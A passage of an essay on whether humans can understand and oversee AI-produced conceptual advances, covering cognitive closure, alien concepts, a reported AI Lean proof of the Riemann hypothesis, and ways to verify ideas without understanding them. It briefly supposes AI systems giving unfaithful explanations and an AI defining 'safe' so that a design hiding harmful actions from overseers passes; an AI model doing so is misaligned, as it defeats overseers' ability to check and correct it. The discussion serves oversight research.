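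They offer all this as a proposal and report no results with human learners. They also point out two weaknesses. The method depends on a cooperative teacher, so they think researchers who suspect a model of deception may do better to inspect its internals. Even an honest model may also be unable to identify the reasons for its behavior, much as native speakers produce grammatical sentences without being able to state the rules, so its explanation could be wrong. Testing the learner on new cases would be one way to find out.

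In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, described a stricter standard called ultra-strong learning. To meet it, a machine must teach a person what it has learned, and that person must then perform better than someone who has studied only the same data. The AlphaZero study lacked that comparison. To test for ultra-strong learning, researchers would have to compare grandmasters who saw AlphaZero's solutions with others who spent the same time on the same puzzles without the solutions.

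In experiments published in 2021, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested people in this way on simple two-player games, using readable rules that a program had learned. People given short rules that were easy to apply did better than people who learned by themselves, but people given rules that were too complicated did worse than those with no explanation. So a correct explanation can do harm if it takes more effort to use than the learner can spare. An overseer given such an explanation may do worse than a colleague who ignored it, and they might not notice.

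### Rules and scores

Chess and the network game both have fixed rules and a clear score. Similarly, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that people usually give predictive models in science their problem, data format and measure of success. The survey describes how a machine can change the language in which it represents things, and invent concepts its designers never specified, as an unsolved problem. AlphaZero may have invented some such concepts, but within a game whose rules stayed the same.

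The researchers depended on scores at every stage. When they looked for concepts, they used AlphaZero's estimates of who was winning to choose which continuations to compare. Its strength justified treating its moves as the correct answers. In the network game, people used scores to decide whom to learn from.

A grandmaster who doubts an AI system's chess idea can play it in fifty games and count the wins. Philosophical concepts have no similar test. Suppose an AI system says that philosophers have confused two kinds of promise, and that only one kind still binds people after the reason for making it is gone. Overseers could study examples and learn to sort new promises as the system does. If they agreed with it 95% of the time, they would have passed the prediction test and could fairly claim to understand the distinction. They still wouldn't know whether it marks a real moral difference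 or only a regularity in how the system sorts promises.

Philosophy also differs from chess in that a new framework may change what counts as answering the question, while a new chess idea leaves the aim of the game unchanged. Overseers can check whether the framework is consistent and whether it fits their firmest judgements about particular cases. But if it implies that some of those judgements are mistaken, they have to decide whether to give up the framework or the judgements, with no equivalent of a game result to decide by.

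This affects both how people would test such ideas and how the ideas would spread. In the network game, a good strategy known to three players in eight could spread through a population because everyone could see who was doing well. People choosing between philosophical frameworks would have to rely on something else, such as how confident or fluent the explanation sounds, and a bad framework could do as well on that basis as a good one.

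## Whether some ideas lie beyond human minds altogether

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves got better at finding them, so humans seem able to learn at least some machine ideas. Several philosophers argue that humans could never grasp some other true ideas, however they were taught. If this is true of even one conceptual advance that an AI system could make, premise 2 is false, because nobody could explain the case for that advance in terms overseers have or can acquire, no matter how many generations tried.

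### The argument from other animals

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) that human minds have limits of this kind. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. The general case for human closure has four steps.

1. Minds are products of evolution, as bodies are, and each kind has its own strengths and blind spots.
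2. Something closed to one kind of mind can be open to another. Some things a monkey can grasp are closed to a rat, and a monkey presumably can't form the concept of an electron.
3. A thing is no less real because some mind can't conceive of it.
4. Nothing guarantees that human beings are the one species whose minds are open to everything.

So there may be true theories that no human could understand. McGinn took much of this from the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) called this kind of limit "epistemic boundedness". He thought it affected every finite mind, evolved or not, because a mind's built-in structure restricts what it can represent. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), a reply to these authors,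 quotes his claim that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". If Fodor is right, there are also thoughts that AI systems cannot have, though not necessarily the same ones that people cannot have.

The four steps show only that closure is possible, as McGinn himself says. Concluding that it is likely requires assuming that people resemble monkeys and rats in the relevant respect. Vlerick (2014) rejects the inference from biological constraints to closure, and computers illustrate why it is doubtful. Engineers can build a computer entirely from one type of logic gate, which performs a single simple operation on two signals. Such a machine is tightly constrained, but with enough memory it can compute anything that any other computer can.

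### Could somebody hand us the answer?

McGinn therefore argued for a particular case, the link between the brain and consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness, and tried to show that people cannot form the concept of that property. Introspection acquaints us with our experiences but not with how they depend on the brain. Looking at the brain shows us things laid out in space, and McGinn could not imagine a spatial property that would make the link intelligible. Inferring hidden properties from what we see doesn't help either, because explaining physical observations only ever requires more physical properties.

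McGinn also thought greater intelligence would make no difference. Our descendants could have enormous frontal lobes and still fail to solve the problem, as long as they formed their concepts through perception and introspection. He allowed that a very different mind might solve it easily, by thinking about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers. Fodor was less sure that having the wrong kind of mind is a separate failing. His review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, *Too hard for our kind of mind*, suggests that not being smart enough and being "smart in the wrong way" may be the same thing.

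If an AI system had such a mind and offered to teach us, most of McGinn's argument would be irrelevant, because it concerns how people could arrive at the concept by themselves. *Epistemic boundedness*, a paper on Fodor's idea, distinguishes lacking the concepts for a hypothesis from several other limits, including "abductive" ones, which presumably concern finding or choosing the right hypothesis. A machine that supplied the hypothesis would spare people the difficulty of finding it. McGinn imagines God offering us the missing property and agrees that this would end the mystery, but he thinks it couldn't happen because we couldn't form the concept. He never shows, however, that being taught is as hopeless as introspection, perception and inference.

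One of McGinn's arguments does apply to teaching. A full theory of how brains produce experience would have to cover bats, and he holds that nobody can understand such a theory without grasping what a bat's experiences are like. People can't do that, just as someone blind from birth can't learn from a lecture what it is like to see red. This is the best candidate in the debate for an idea closed to human minds, but the argument applies only to ideas that require a particular experience. Someone blind from birth can still learn the physics of colour and check a claim about wavelengths, and most new frameworks in mathematics or alignment research probably don't require any particular experience either.

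### Language, colleagues and instruments

Daniel Dennett thought the comparison with animals was misleading. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he pointed out that a monkey can understand neither the questions about electrons nor the answers, so it isn't baffled by them. People do understand the questions that baffle them, and they have language, which lets them build and take in an unlimited number of new sentences, and a culture that preserves what earlier generations worked out.

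This is a real difference, but understanding a question doesn't guarantee that you could understand its answer. McGinn's example is a "Humean" mind, named after David Hume, which can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. Such a mind could notice that water boils and wonder why, but it could never understand the answer because it could never form the idea of a molecule. Dennett's reply shows that we aren't in the monkey's position, but we may still be in the Humean mind's.

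Boudry and colleagues object that these arguments concern a single brain without tools. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, but instruments have made it as easy to study as visible light. No scientist could model the climate unaided, and no single physicist understands every detail of how the Higgs boson was found, though physicists collectively do. Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited 40,000 years ago and reported that humans would never understand curved space-time because they had evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly. The report would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since then.

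The story is a good warning against pronouncing an idea closed too early. It is weaker evidence that no idea is closed, because a list of ideas that people once found unthinkable and now teach to undergraduates can include only ideas that turned out to be open.

The comparison with instruments also has a gap. An ultraviolet camera turns ultraviolet light into a picture people can see. An instrument for alien ideas would have to turn them into ideas people can think, and the dispute is about whether anything could do that. Writing, mathematics and colleagues have greatly extended human thought, but people had to invent and learn each piece of mathematics they used.

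Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to be more like a swamp than a wall, with each step taking more effort than the last but none being impossible. They put the burden of proof on the pessimists, who would have to show that no combination of present and future tools could help. That is fair if the question is whether science must someday stop, but an overseer with a deadline can fail just as easily when progress is slow as when it is impossible. If an idea takes three centuries of work to understand, the claim that advances can always be made legible can still be true on the eventual reading of "always", but it is false on the trained reading.

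### Following a theory without being able to picture it

A tesseract is the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Probably nobody can picture one, but its corners are easy to count. Each corner of a square has two coordinates that are either 0 or 1, each corner of a cube has three, and each corner of a tesseract has four, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. An edge joins two corners that differ in exactly one coordinate, so four edges meet at every corner. Since each edge has two ends, there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges.

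Boudry and colleagues use the tesseract to distinguish two kinds of access that people conflate when they talk about "closure". People have representational access to something if they can develop an accurate theory of it, and imaginative access if the theory also makes intuitive sense to them. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, had already accused McGinn of confusing the two. They think his descriptions of spinning heads and deep bafflement show at most that the true theory of consciousness would feel strange. Quantum mechanics also feels strange, yet physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions.

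The accusation is only partly fair to the 1989 paper. In it, McGinn considers and rejects the possibility that we already have the explanation and merely feel mystified by it. He claims that we can't form the concept at all. But at a crucial step, his evidence is that whatever we found in the brain, "we would always be baffled" about how it gave rise to consciousness. The accusation is fair to that step, because he is predicting how people would feel. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that refuting the argument doesn't prove human minds are open to everything.

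The tesseract also shows that an idea can be legible without being intuitive. Anyone who follows the counting can check it without being able to picture the shape. But intuition helps catch mistakes. Boudry and colleagues describe how a beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics, while an expert can often sense that a conclusion is wrong before finding the error. An overseer who can manipulate a machine's framework but has no feel for it is in the beginner's position. This matters more in philosophy than in physics, where experiments expose many of the errors that intuition misses.

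### From universal computers to universal explainers

David Deutsch makes a much stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that human beings are "universal explainers". He argues from the fact that a universal computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that any other computer can run. If minds are physical systems, and a computer can reproduce whatever a physical system does, then a person with enough time and paper could in principle carry out every step that any other mind goes through. Minds would then differ only in speed and memory, and technology can add to both. Deutsch thinks that claiming something is forever beyond human explanation is no better than appealing to the supernatural. McGinn would deny that, because he thinks the explanation humans can't reach is a natural one that another kind of mind might have.

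The weak step is the one from carrying out a computation to understanding it. Euclid's method finds the largest number that divides both 48 and 18 by dividing the larger by the smaller, then repeating with the smaller number and the remainder until nothing is left over. Dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. A child who can divide could do this without knowing why it works. To understand it, the child has to see that any number that divides both 48 and 18 must also divide the remainder, so no common divisor is lost.

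In the same way, somebody who worked through an AI system's calculations on paper would learn its answer but not its reasons. John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols, without knowing what any of the symbols mean. One well-known reply is that the person and the rules together understand Chinese. Even if that is correct, it doesn't help here, because the overseer who has to judge the work is in the person's position.

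Fodor criticised psychologists who thought that the mind is assembled from simple parts. He wrote that the possibility in principle of building complicated processes from simple ones "doesn't begin to imply" that any realistic kind of learning would build them. Likewise, a brain might be capable of some way of thinking even though no sequence of lessons would produce it.

Time and memory also matter. A fairly small language model with a billion parameters does roughly two billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word it produces. A person doing one every ten seconds as a full-time job would need about 2,800 years to finish. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that differences like this affect what it means to know something. One of his examples is a prime number with almost 13 million digits,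 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. "The next prime after that one" also picks out exactly one number, and the simple procedure of testing each larger number in turn would find it, but having the procedure isn't the same as knowing the number. Boolos's inference is a more extreme case, since no physical device could write out its first-order derivation.

Deutsch would presumably agree that following rules isn't understanding, because he thinks people understand things by creating explanations. But then the universality of computers no longer supports his conclusion. He needs a separate reason to think that human creativity can reach every explanation, and the main one available is how much humans have already explained. That record is impressive, and nobody has yet produced a true theory that some mind understands but no trained human can. This is some evidence for his view, but until recently there were no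 nonhuman minds that could have produced such a theory.

### Alien concepts in machines

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the dispute to AI systems by comparing the concepts a machine understands with those a person understands. The person will lack some of the machine's concepts but may be able to learn them with effort or a good explanation. They call a machine's concept alien if people cannot effectively translate it into human terms or understand it. They conjecture that general intelligences based on neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behavior.

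Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they give no arguments for this conjecture. They propose it because research on the inner workings of models could hardly succeed if it were false, which is a reason to hope that it is true. The strong version is that people can understand everything important about how such a system behaves, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. Both versions apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", a term that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. The definition will need care, because if two minds belong to the same class whenever each can understand the other, the conjecture is true by definition and leaves open whether people and AI systems share a class.

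Their account of alien concepts also treats untranslatable concepts as incomprehensible. Kuhn's cases suggest otherwise, because historians learn vocabularies that they can't translate. A concept would threaten premise 2 only if humans could neither translate nor learn it. Even then, it might do no harm if the machine used it only to find an idea and could justify that idea in other terms.

The weak version might also be true but not very reassuring. If people could understand 99% of what a system does, the other 1% might still include its most original work.

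*Xeno-Interpretability* gives a mathematical reason to expect concepts without human equivalents. Each possible property of a model's internal state corresponds to the set of states that have it, and a model with *N* possible states has 2ᴺ such sets. With only 300 states, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. Short human descriptions can cover almost none of these sets.

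This shows much less than it seems to, because nearly all the sets are arbitrary collections that no model would ever use, as the paper acknowledges. A model's parameters compute any distinction it does use, so a copy of those parameters is a finite description of that distinction. The description may be billions of numbers long, and a human reader may learn nothing from it. But the obstacle is then complexity, as it was for the person doing calculations on paper, and we need not suppose that anything is indescribable.

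The paper's more useful idea is that researchers can identify a concept before they can interpret it, for example by locating a pattern in a model's activity, switching it on and off, and measuring what changes. A hypothetical example is a pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as expected, and an exception that changes how a legal rule applies. "Broken expectation" is roughly what these have in common, but the pattern might represent something more exact. The paper also suggests that such patterns haven't turned up more often because most studies begin with a human label, such as "refusal" or "truth", and look for a match inside the model, so they mainly find familiar concepts.

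### Closed, or not yet taught

*Xeno-Interpretability* proposes looking for patterns that researchers can reliably find again, that affect the model's behaviour when altered, and that human labels keep failing to fit. If naturalists in 1850 could have examined a modern language model this way, they might have found a pattern that responded to passages about peacocks' tails, pigeon breeding and woodpeckers' beaks. Switching it off would have made the model's answers on all these subjects worse, and none of the naturalists' labels would have quite fitted it. The pattern would have passed all three tests, yet it stood for natural selection, which Darwin explained to the general public nine years later.

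So these tests can show that a model has a concept which people lack, but not that people can't acquire it. They also help check whether teaching failed because there was nothing to learn. If switching off a pattern in the model makes it worse at something that matters, the model probably relies on that pattern, and a failure to teach it can't be explained by the pattern being meaningless.

Failed attempts to teach a concept can never prove that it is closed to human minds, because a single later success would show that it is open. The failures are stronger evidence if each attempt would have been likely to succeed with a learnable concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overseers initially give a concept a 10% chance of being closed, and that 20 independent attempts to teach it all fail. If each attempt would have had a 20% chance of success with a learnable concept, the probability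 that the concept is closed rises to about 91%. If each would have had only a 2% chance, it rises to about 14%. Nobody knows the right figure for the hardest learnable concepts, and attempts that all use the same teaching method are hardly independent.

The way learners fail would be more informative. Suppose guessing would give a score of 50% on new cases. If people's scores rise slowly with practice, to 53% and then 58%, the concept is hard but probably open to them. If their scores stay at 50% after a thousand hours and several changes of method, closure becomes more plausible. It becomes more plausible still if several different AI systems also learn the concept quickly from the same lessons, since that would suggest the difficulty lay with the human learners rather than the lessons.

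The strongest evidence that some ideas lie beyond human minds would be an explanation of what people are missing. Doctors know which light-sensitive cells are absent or unusual in colour blindness, so they don't infer the condition just from a patient's repeated failure to tell red from green. No comparable explanation exists for an inability to grasp certain concepts. McGinn later proposed that people can only understand things as combinations of simple elements that interact according to laws, but Boudry and colleagues call this speculative and say it has little connection with current cognitive science.

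They also see a paradox in any such proposal. To explain why people can't understand consciousness, McGinn would need to know a good deal about consciousness, which on his own view he can't. This problem is less serious when a machine already has the concept. Researchers could then study from outside how the machine uses it, and test which human abilities fail when people try to use it too.

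## Accepting a result that nobody understands

People often rely on results they can't follow. A patient who knows no chemistry can reasonably take a drug that did well in trials, and an engineer can use a theorem without reading its proof. If overseers could accept an AI system's ideas in the same way, it would matter much less whether humans can understand all of them. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the most famous open problem in their subject within about a day, before anyone understood it.

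### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The problem was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how far the number of primes differs from a standard estimate. The first million whole numbers contain 78,498 primes, and the standard formula predicts about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which for a million is 1,000. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. He conjectured that every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

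On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It was about 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it came with no explanatory paper. Alpöge had guided the work for months but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, announced that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks.

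1. **The statement is right.** Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's formal version of the hypothesis.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found that they matched. Without this check, an altered definition somewhere in the code could have made the theorem trivial.
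4. **Every step follows.** Lean's kernel, the part of the program that does the checking, accepted the proof, and so did several checkers written by other people. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, which assumes standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the checks correspond to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier. None of the checks required anyone to understand the proof. People had to read the short statement of the theorem, and programs did the rest. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying of the result, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

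A proof that people could read did worse. Also on 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, Torres reports, people using AI models had written to Vakil about problems in it. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements false as printed. They also showed, according to McBurnett, that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. In fairness to Masullo, Vakil had posted the draft a year earlier than planned.

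### What people have learned from the proof

Alpöge released the proof on the same day as two other results made with a lot of AI help. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked the three by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof that a flow can break down in a finite time under the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. People can read that proof. Next came a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Its strategy is clear, but the paper still needs proper writing. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

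Alpöge first explained the lack of a paper by saying that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. A few days later he admitted that this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Someone who read 20 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 12 years to finish. Alpöge also said that most of those pages were probably unnecessary.

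That seems to be true. McBurnett reports that by 30 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein had published a 265-page explanation and a 45-page outline of the shorter version. Jimmie Adriazola had produced a 73-page account that lists the steps still taken on trust. AI models did most of the drafting for both Rubinstein and Adriazola.

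Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three parts.

- **An upper bound from number theory.** A weighted count of primes exceeds its expected value by barely more than *x*^½ throughout certain ranges of *x*, and there are such ranges as far out as anyone cares to look.
- **No zeros to the right of the line.** A zero with real part 0.6 would make the weighted count swing by something like *x*^0.6. When *x* is 10²⁰, that is 10¹², a hundred times larger than *x*^½. The gap keeps widening as *x* grows, so the upper bound rules out such a zero.
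- **Symmetry.** Zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line. If there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

Mathematicians already understand the analysis and the symmetry well. The difficulty is in the upper bound, which uses chains of "theta lifts", a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a given *x*, a chain has about √*x* links, or ten billion when *x* is 10²⁰. The atlas also records a separate machine check that the Riemann hypothesis follows if the upper bound is assumed. So a reader who can't follow the proof of the upper bound can still see exactly what they are taking on trust, which is much better than having to trust 17 million lines.

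Early readers found that the proof uses existing mathematics on an enormous scale. Tao's first impression was that it draws on the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory and geometry. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five. Zador isn't a mathematician and did the sorting automatically, and a very long proof might well touch more fields because of its length alone. Still, Zador reports that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof.

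In March, Tao said that the problem would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected, as Williams recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof may contain such a connection. Williams thinks it is too early to tell, although the Lean and Mathlib communities expect people to find "new ideas" in it. But on present evidence, the proof isn't the kind of conceptual advance that would test whether every such advance can be made legible. It is hard to read mainly because it is long and uses so much specialised mathematics.

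A related result from October supports this. OpenAI released an AI proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that has most of the same consequences. Mathematicians had long expected that any proof would need new concepts. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had worked through the proof and found that it combined familiar ideas in a surprising way. Some of these experts had developed the techniques it used, so they had little new vocabulary to learn.

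Asvin G. imagined a 10,000-page formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis with no reusable idea in it. The actual proof was six times as long, but it seems to contain something reusable. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to a broader version of the hypothesis, on the assumption that three published theorems are correct. However, an AI company can extend a method without any person understanding why it works.

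### Is an unreadable proof still a proof?

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who work on the philosophy of mathematics and science, argue that a genuine proof must be both logical and intelligible. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede 2026), which responds to an earlier AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, defines a logical proof as one that a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, share and use to make further progress. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first seeing why the theorem was true. AI systems have made it possible to have a logical proof alone, which in their view answers the question without solving the problem.

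They don't think intelligibility is enough either. One of their examples is William Thurston's theorem about three-dimensional shapes. Critics complained in 1993 that Thurston had provided a major insight without a complete proof, which could discourage others from working on the problem.

De Toffoli and Duede connect intelligibility with justification in a later essay on the Riemann case, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives them a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. In practice they trust one another's results in fields outside their own, but in principle any of them could check the proofs. De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs have had to be intelligible and shareable to play this role.

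They are right that mathematicians want understanding and that 17 million lines of code don't provide it. Their point about justification is less convincing. Anyone with enough computing power can run the checkers on Alpöge's proof, or write a new checker if they distrust the existing ones. They then have to trust the hardware, the checker and their own reading of a short statement, whereas someone who reads a 940-page proof has to trust their own attention on every page. Masullo's draft shows how much careful readers can miss.

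For people who want to use the result, knowing that it is true may be enough. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of them are now theorems. Some depend on the generalised version of the hypothesis, which Alpöge's code also proves. For example, there is a fast way to test whether a number is prime by running the same small calculation with different starting values. If the generalised hypothesis holds, a 100-digit number that passes with every starting value up to about 106,000 must be prime. A programmer can now rely on that without knowing why the hypothesis is true. (The practical gain is small, since other reliable tests already existed.)

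But mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, as Williams notes. They wanted a proof mainly for the ideas in it, and they don't have those yet.

Tao answers that mathematicians should now put more effort into what he calls digestion, which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing proofs. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao calls the last stage canonicalization, when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof", and says it is the most valuable part of the process. AI systems can help, although Tao calls their record at exposition "decidedly mixed" because they explain trivial steps at length and interesting ones too briefly.

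This approach lets mathematicians accept a theorem first and understand it later, because a delay in understanding doesn't make the theorem any less certain. If they take ten years to understand it, anyone who used it in the meantime will not have been wrong to do so.

### When the paper and the proof are different arguments

When an AI system provides both a formal proof and a readable paper, it is natural to assume that the proof guarantees the theorem and the paper explains why it holds. In September 2026, OpenAI released a paper and a formal proof written in Lean when it announced that a fluid governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time if an outside force pushes it. De Toffoli and Duede wrote that the paper appeared to contain the informal version of the Lean proof.

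Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. They argue more generally that when an AI system translates a written argument into Lean, a successful check may be no evidence that the written argument is correct. The system only has to find some valid proof of the same theorem.

An invented example shows how this can mislead a reader. Suppose a paper says that *x*² − 2*x* + 2 is never zero for real *x*, "because a polynomial with a positive constant term is never zero". The Lean file proves this by rewriting the polynomial as (*x* − 1)² + 1, which is always at least 1. The theorem is true and the checker accepts the file, but the paper's reason is wrong. A reader who believed that reason would conclude that *x*² − 3*x* + 2 is never zero either, although it is zero when *x* is 1.

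The paper in this example does not faithfully explain the result, since it does not give the grounds on which the result actually rests. Overseers could easily miss this, because the readable argument and the certificate support the same conclusion. They would correctly accept the theorem but misunderstand why it holds, and they might only find out when they applied the supposed reason to something new. In some ways this is worse than having no paper, because overseers with only the 17 million lines of Lean would know that they didn't understand the result.

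Naskręcki's atlas reduces the risk by linking each step of its explanation to the matching lines of Lean, so a reader can check whether the formal proof uses that step. This takes more work than writing a plausible summary, and it is possible only because there is a formal proof to compare the explanation with.

### Who checks the definition?

People could rely on the Lean checks without understanding the proof because they already understood the question. Programs confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement, but people judged that this statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. They could judge this confidently because everything in the statement had a settled meaning long before Claude existed.

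In a conceptual advance, the definition or the framing of the question is itself new. A proof checker can still test what follows from it, but not whether it is the right definition to use. For example, the definition of a limit allows how close *h* must be to zero (δ) to depend on the margin of error (ε). Suppose somebody instead requires a single δ that works for every ε. The new version looks almost the same, but it requires the quantity to equal its limit exactly for all small enough nonzero *h*. The quantity 2*x* + *h*, whose limit gives the slope of *y* = *x*², never does that, so under the new definition the curve has no slope anywhere. A proof checker would confirm this theorem, but mathematicians would reject the definition because they knew the curve had a slope before they defined slope.

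A bad definition can have much worse consequences in alignment research. An AI system might define a design as "safe" if informed overseers would never object to anything they see it do, and then prove in Lean that its own design is safe. The proof could be flawless and the design still harmful, because a design that hides its harmful actions from overseers also meets the definition. Somebody has to notice this by thinking about what safety is for, because rechecking the proof wouldn't reveal it.

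Overseers can still use a checker here. They can ask for a list of a definition's implications, have a program verify the list, and compare it with what they already believe. The altered definition of a limit would fail as soon as someone asked about *y* = *x*². A definition of "safe" might fail when someone asked about a design that deceives people. This works as long as the overseers think of the right cases and are surer of those cases than of the new definition. People have to rely on argument to accept even very successful definitions, such as Turing's and Church's definitions of computability, because no formal proof can show that a definition captures an informal idea.

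Alpöge seems to think that this kind of work also remains to be done for the Riemann hypothesis. According to McBurnett, Alpöge thinks the real lesson of the proof is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, because real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If so, the theorem came before the conceptual advance, and mathematicians would still have to judge the new definitions, however many checkers had accepted the proof.

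### Convincing someone who can't see the difference

Overseers who can't follow an idea may still have reason to accept it. One way to get such a reason is to ask the system questions that it would be very unlikely to answer correctly if it were wrong. Suppose you can't tell red from green, and a friend says that two balls which look identical to you are different colours. You hold them behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, show them again and ask whether you swapped them. If the balls were identical, your friend could only guess, and the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, you can be almost certain that the balls differ, even though you still can't see the difference.

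In an interactive proof, a weak computer checks the answers of a far more powerful one by sending it queries. Computer scientists have shown that the weak computer can in this way verify, with near certainty, answers it could never have worked out alone. But somebody first has to state the question precisely enough for the exchange to test it.

A similar test would work on the AI system that claims philosophers have confused two kinds of promise. Overseers could rewrite a hundred promises with different names, settings and wording, and ask the system to sort them again. If it sorted nearly all of them as before, the distinction would be more than a reaction to surface wording. But a system that sorted promises by whether people made them on a weekday would also pass if the rewriting kept the days. Passing the test would therefore show that the promises differ, but not that the difference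 matters morally.

### Judging a framework by its predictions

Overseers may be able to check a framework's predictions even if nobody understands the framework. Suppose they initially give a framework a 1% chance of being right (the numbers here are invented). It makes three independent predictions, each with a 90% chance of coming true if the framework is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. If all three come true, the probability that the framework is right rises to about 88%. Overseers could then reasonably start relying on it, at least for similar predictions.

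Part of alignment research can use this method. A framework might imply that models trained in a certain way will behave well in tests but badly when given an unusual task, and researchers could train some small models to find out. But the most important claims concern systems more capable than any that exist. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well for centuries, but it would have failed as a guide for a trip to Mars. A framework could likewise predict the behaviour of today's models well and fail on the first model able to do great harm.

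Most philosophical claims don't predict anything that an instrument could record. One example is the claim that a certain kind of promise stops binding people when the reason for it is gone. This claim might predict that thoughtful people will come to agree with it, but thoughtful people also come to agree with mistaken claims, especially when a very capable system argues for them.

### Trusting a good record

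The last substitute is the system's track record. People already rely on track records when they can't inspect an expert's judgement. An experienced nurse may be sure that a patient is getting worse before any measurement shows it. If asked why, the nurse might mention the patient's colour, and a doctor might correctly reply that colour is a poor guide. But if the judgement never depended on colour, the doctor has learned nothing about the patient by refuting that argument. Worse, the nurse may abandon a sound judgement because the argument invented to support it was weak. It would be more useful to ask how many such patients the nurse has seen and how often the feeling was right.

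AlphaGo shows the same split in a machine. It chose moves partly by searching through sequences of play, which it could have displayed. It also used a network's estimate of how promising each position was. The network learned to make these estimates from an enormous number of games, and there was no list of reasons behind them. An engineer could make such a program print a few sequences selected to agree with the estimate. Those sequences might well convince a spectator that the move was good, but the spectator would still know almost nothing about why the network rated the resulting position highly.

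This is a problem for premise 1, that every genuine conceptual advance has a finite case for it. If a system favours a framework because of faint patterns across billions of documents, there may be no argument of readable length that contains its reasons. Premise 1 could still hold, because somebody might build a separate case that people can check, but nothing guarantees that such a case exists. The system's track record is a finite case that people can read, but it is a case for trusting the system rather than for the idea itself.

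A useful record also has to be fairly long. A system that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent cases without a mistake, so overseers who want to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 1% need about 300 scored cases with no errors. Mathematicians could collect that many quickly, but they would have to count failed attempts, which a list of proofs that passed Lean leaves out.

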